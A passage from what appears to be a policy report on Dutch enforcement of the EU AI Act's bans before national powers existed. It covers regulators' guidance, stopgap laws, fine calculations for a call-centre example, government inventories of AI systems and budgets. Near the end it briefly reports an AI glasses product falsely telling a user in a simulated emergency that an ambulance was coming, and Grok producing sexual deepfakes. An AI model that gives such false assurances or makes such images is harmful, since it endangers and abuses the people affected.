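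The Commission's guidelines listed factors for judging whether harm is significant, such as its severity, its duration and whether it can be reversed, but set no amount above which a gambler's losses become significant. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a final interpretation. A Dutch regulator would still have to decide how relevant a particular piece of data is to a particular benefit, and how the bans relate to Dutch rules on gambling, credit and social security.

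### What the AP published afterwards

The AP kept writing about the bans, mostly as part of its work on AI risks. In February 2025, it connected the ban on manipulation to companion apps and mental health chatbots. Users can forget they are talking to AI and become dependent on it, and the ban is meant to prevent significant harm from such systems. This warned developers, but the AP did not say at what point a friendly chatbot becomes illegal.

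From 18 April to 6 May 2025, the AP also consulted on emotion recognition in consumer devices and customer service, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority opened consultation on societal use of emotion Artificial Intelligence*. The consultation was for the AP's report on AI risks and excluded work and education, where the ban applies.

The AP does not appear to have published a full guide to the bans, but it did write guides on AI literacy, the act's requirement that organisations make sure their staff understand AI. The second, *Verder bouwen aan AI-geletterdheid* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), draws on responses to a call for input and explains what steps organisations could take. The AP published it without waiting for the implementing act. With the consumer authority ACM, the AP also asked for input on customer service chatbots and promised draft guidelines.

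The AP had a good reason to be more careful with the bans. The Commission had already explained them at length, and a different Dutch reading could have left companies with conflicting advice. But it could have applied the Commission's guidelines to Dutch cases, such as a municipality that selects benefit recipients for a home visit. The Council of Europe (2025), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, published guidelines in Dutch that December with chapters on individual bans, including those on social scoring, crime prediction and emotion recognition.

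## Acting against a banned system before the powers exist

While the AP was explaining the bans, no Dutch regulator could enforce them under the AI Act. Anyone who wanted to stop a banned system had to rely on older laws, which cover some of the banned practices well and others hardly at all.

### The two parts of the enforcement gap

The EU legislators caused the first part of the gap, from February to August 2025, by starting the bans six months before the rules on fines. Even if the Dutch parliament had passed its law early, the AP could not have imposed the act's fines in March 2025.

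Since 2 August 2025, the powers have been missing mainly because the Dutch implementing act is late. On 8 November 2024, a day after the AP and the RDI sent their final advice, the state secretary for digitalisation told parliament that the law would not be ready in time. In his answers, recorded in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), he added that the Netherlands had argued unsuccessfully for longer deadlines during the AI Act negotiations.

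The Dutch delay explains only part of what was missing after August 2025. The AI Act's own procedures for investigating AI systems probably applied only from August 2026, so even a regulator designated on time would have lacked them for a year. But it could have imposed fines, and it could have demanded documents and entered business premises under general Dutch administrative law. Without the implementing act, the AP could do none of this to enforce the bans.

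Dutch administrative law allows a fine only if a legal rule defined both the violation and the penalty before the violation took place. An employer that used a banned system in 2025 and stopped before the implementing act took effect will therefore probably never receive an AI Act fine for it. If the employer continues, the AP can probably fine it only for use after that date.

### What regulators could do under older laws

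The GDPR was the AP's strongest instrument, since most of the banned systems also conflict with it. The AP can order an organisation to stop processing personal data unlawfully and can impose a fine. It also supervises police compliance with separate data protection rules, which matter for the bans on crime prediction and real-time identification.

The AP investigated how the student finance agency DUO selected students for fraud checks and concluded that the method was discriminatory and illegal. It could do so under the GDPR even though the profile DUO used might not count as AI. According to the AP's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2024* (2025), the education minister took steps to compensate for the harm and improve the method, partly because of the AP's interim findings.

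In other respects the GDPR is narrower, because it applies only to personal data and mainly binds the organisation that decides how to use the data. It largely doesn't cover a developer that sells emotion recognition software without processing any data itself, whereas the AI Act bans the sale as well as the use. Under the GDPR, the AP usually has to examine whether an organisation had a valid reason to process the data and needed to do so, while under the AI Act it only has to show that the system meets the conditions of a ban.

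Other regulators could cover some of these gaps. When a company misleads consumers, the ACM can act without having to show that the company used personal data. But consumer law covers only what businesses do to consumers, so it does not protect people as employees, pupils or benefit recipients.

The AFM was better placed to act. According to the cabinet's letter on supervision, Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026), the AFM already enforces rules meant to prevent financial firms from manipulating or exploiting customers, including rules on careful service and product design. If a lender used AI to push expensive loans on people in financial distress, the AFM could probably intervene without the AI Act.

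The remaining regulators could do less against banned systems. The RDI can supervise algorithms that keep telecom networks stable and secure, which has little to do with the bans. Employers have a legal duty to limit work stress, so the Labour Inspectorate might treat constant emotional monitoring as a cause of it. But it would then be enforcing the rules on working conditions, which an employer might satisfy by monitoring less rather than stopping.

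These laws are weakest against manipulation that doesn't use personal data. Suppose a foundation uses AI to produce deceptive videos that persuade people to stop taking their medicine, and shows everyone the same videos. If people become seriously ill, this could well break the ban on manipulation. But the foundation processes no data about its viewers and sells them nothing, so neither the AP nor the ACM has obvious grounds to act. The cabinet acknowledges in its letter that such manipulation exists, but offers no temporary solution.

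### Going to court

The civil courts were the only route that covered all the bans. The state secretary told parliament in November 2024 that a violation counts as a tort, an unlawful act for which the victim can claim damages. A victim can also ask a judge to order the company to stop. In urgent cases, summary proceedings lead to a provisional decision within weeks.

The main difficulty with civil claims is evidence. A regulator can demand a company's files, but an employee who suspects that software is scoring her voice has to convince a judge with what she can find out herself. She may also have to pay a lawyer, and she may not want to sue her employer. To get damages, she must show that the system harmed her. The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI liability directive that would have made such claims easier to prove, so ordinary Dutch liability law applies. Civil claims are therefore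 more useful to organisations with money and expertise than to individual victims.

### One call centre at three dates

Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of €1 billion runs a call centre in the Netherlands. Its software scores employees' anger and frustration from their voices, and managers use the scores in performance reviews. The company has no medical or safety reason for this, so it breaks the ban on emotion recognition at work.

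In March 2025, the AP could act only under the GDPR. The recordings and the scores are personal data, so the company needs a legal basis for using them. Employees' consent would rarely be valid, because they can hardly refuse their employer. The company could argue that it has a legitimate interest in good customer service, but it would struggle to show that this requires measuring employees' emotions. The AP could order the company to stop and fine it up to €40 million.

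The company's works council, which represents the staff, might be faster. *Prohibited AI Practices*, by the Dutch law firm Law & More, notes that an employer needs the works council's consent for any monitoring of its staff. If the company never asked for consent, the council can declare the decision void and, if necessary, go to court. But it has to know about the software to object in time.

The position was the same in September 2025, even though the AI Act's rules on fines had applied for a month. A member state that had arranged its supervision on time could have fined the same call centre up to €70 million, while the maximum in the Netherlands was still €40 million.

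Once the implementing act takes effect, the AP will also be able to use the AI Act to demand the technical documentation, order the company to stop and take action against the supplier. The company can then no longer argue in its defence that its interest in good service outweighs its employees' privacy.

| | March 2025 | September 2025 | After the implementing act |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP under the GDPR | Up to €40 million | Up to €40 million | Up to €40 million |
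| AP under the AI Act | No power; rules on fines do not apply yet | No power; Dutch law is missing | Up to €70 million |
| Action against a supplier that only sells the software | Civil court | Civil court | AP or civil court |

Article 83(5) of the GDPR caps fines for the most serious violations at €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The corresponding figures in Article 99(3) of the AI Act are €35 million and 7%. In both laws, the percentage gives the higher amount once turnover exceeds €500 million, so for any large company the AI Act's maximum is 1.75 times that of the GDPR.

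For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is higher under the GDPR, because the AI Act caps their fines at the lower of the two amounts. A call centre with a turnover of €10 million would risk at most €700,000 under the AI Act, but in theory up to €20 million under the GDPR.

The AP could not simply add the two maximums together. The draft bill, *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, requires it to follow the AI Act's rules for setting fines, under which it must consider fines already imposed under other laws for the same conduct. Regulators also rarely impose the maximum. The higher maximum therefore probably matters less in this case than the power to act against the supplier and the simpler evidence needed.

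### The government's search for banned systems

The government could also look for violations in its own organisations without new powers, and it already had some information to start from. In October 2024, the Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), which examines the central government's spending and performance, published *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, a survey of 70 government organisations. The Court asked them to list the AI systems they used and those they had experimented with in the previous five years, and to estimate each system's risk category under the AI Act.

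The organisations listed 433 systems, of which 120 were in use. They classified two as banned, neither of which was in use. But a few of the 11 organisations that were interviewed were not sure whether they had any banned systems.

The Court of Audit did not check the answers, and its findings give reason to doubt the classifications. Three organisations used AI to compare fingerprints, and one classed it as minimal risk, one as limited risk and one as high risk. Differences in how they used it may explain part of the disagreement. For 42 of the 287 systems in use or under test, the category was unknown. The Court of Audit pointed out that organisations have an incentive to choose a low category because it carries fewer obligations. It left out simple rule-based systems, as well as AI for military purposes and national security.

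In early November 2024, the central government's chief information officer began a separate search limited to the bans, which the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties described in a letter to parliament of 17 March 2025. The request went to all ministries and covered the agencies, inspectorates and other bodies under their responsibility. They had to report which banned systems they used, which they had already switched off, which fell under an exception and why, and which work processes the systems were part of.

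The ministries classified their systems themselves, using a guide. A guide of this kind, the Ministerie van BZK's *AI-verordening Handreiking AI-systemen*, tells organisations to start with their existing inventories, add what is missing, decide which systems count as AI and then classify them.

The ministries reported no banned systems and none that they had stopped because of the search. This may be right, since the Court of Audit had found only two among 433. But parliament could not check this, because ministries had to provide details only if a system was banned or fell under an exception. The government therefore had no central list of the systems examined, and a ministry's report of no banned systems did not show how carefully it had looked.

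The state secretary expected the ministries' replies by the end of January 2025, but the Commission published its guidelines, the most detailed explanation of the bans, on 4 February. The ministries therefore had to judge difficult cases, such as risk profiles for detecting fraud, without the guidelines. In the March letter, the ministry did not mention any plan to repeat the search using them. The search also did not cover municipalities, although they decide whom to check for welfare fraud.

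The government did well to search before the bans began to apply, but the result is weak evidence that it complied. A list of all the systems, with a short reason for each classification, would have taken more work, but the AP or the Court of Audit could then have checked a sample.

### Complaints, warnings and court cases

No Dutch fine, court judgment or published investigation based on one of the eight original bans appears to be known as of December 2026. It is hard to infer from this how common violations are, because the AP could not open an AI Act case and a complaint about a banned system may well have reached it as an ordinary privacy complaint. The AP knew that people might not recognise AI in their own complaints. In 2024 it held several meetings with complaint desks and interest groups about how to identify AI, as a first step towards sharing information on incidents.

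The closest court case concerned Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company X.AI. Golunova (2026) reports in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* that the social media platform X let users edit posted images with Grok in late 2025. Offlimits, a Dutch expertise centre for online abuse, summoned the companies on 24 February 2026 with backing from a victim support fund. On 26 March, Rechtbank Amsterdam (2026) prohibited Grok and X from generating and distributing images that undress people and child sexual abuse material. The order covers images of people who live in the Netherlands, and also the making and distribution of such images there.

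The EU's ban on these images did not apply until December 2026, so the court cannot have relied on it. The case shows that a judge can stop a harmful AI practice within about a month, with no AI regulator involved. But Offlimits had expertise and financial support, and the images were public. The employees in the call centre would have no such expertise or support, and no public evidence to point to.

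The AP could also investigate products and warn the public. In November 2026 it published a test of six pairs of AI camera glasses, which Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026) describes. In a simulated emergency, a user asked one pair for help with resuscitation, and it replied several times that an ambulance was on its way when none was. The AP advised consumers not to buy such glasses. It did not name the brands, because it had tested only a sample.

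A month earlier, the AP had warned of possible risks in debt collectors' growing use of AI, according to Nieuws.nl's *AP ziet mogelijke risico's bij inzet van AI door incassobureaus* (2026). Debt collection is an obvious place to look for AI that exploits people's financial situation. The AP did not find in either warning that anyone had broken a ban, but both warnings show that it could do useful work on AI without the implementing act.

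### Money and staff

Limited staff restricted what the AP could do under existing law. In its annual report for 2024, it wrote that complaints had waited too long, that it had been able to start too few investigations of its own, and that it had too little capacity for supervising algorithms and AI. *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens ontvangt veel klachten over camera's* (Van Trigt, 2026) reports that the AP received more than 13,500 complaints and tips about possible GDPR violations in 2025, 75% more than the year before. An employee who complained about emotion recognition could therefore face a long wait.

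The AP, which had requested money in 2024, urged the new government in March 2026 to speed up implementation of the AI Act, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government*. The cabinet presented its supervision plan the following month without a budget. It wrote that the new tasks might require extra money, or that regulators might have to set different priorities within their existing budgets.

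In September 2026, the government budgeted €56.8 million for the AP for 2027, €3.1 million less than in 2026. *Bezuiniging op AP verzwakt privacytoezicht* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the amount will fall further, to €49.4 million in 2030, while the AP says it needs €100 million. Even if the AP's estimate is too high, it is hard to see how the AP could take on most of the AI Act's supervision with a shrinking budget. The implementing act could still bring extra money, because the cabinet wants the bill fully funded.

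### The cabinet's defence

The cabinet's argument that careful design justified the delay has some merit. The AI Act affects many existing laws and regulators, and a hasty division of tasks could have led to disputes about who was responsible for what. Asking for more time was reasonable in November 2024, when the regulators had only just given their advice.

The argument is less convincing for the seventeen months that followed, because the cabinet hardly changed the regulators' proposal for the bans. The state secretary had also said the cabinet wanted to decide as soon as possible so that the future regulators could prepare.

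The cabinet also stresses that the AI Act adds to existing law and that the bans apply even without a Dutch regulator. This is a better defence, because the GDPR covers much of what Article 5 prohibits. But it works only if the AP has enough staff to use the GDPR against these practices, and it does not help with manipulation that involves no personal data. In the questions collected by the Vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken, JA21 asked which powers regulators could use in the meantime and how the cabinet would prevent a lack of enforcement. In its letter, the cabinet partly answers the first question with examples of what the AP, the ACM and the RDI can already do, but it gives no plan for preventing a lack of enforcement.
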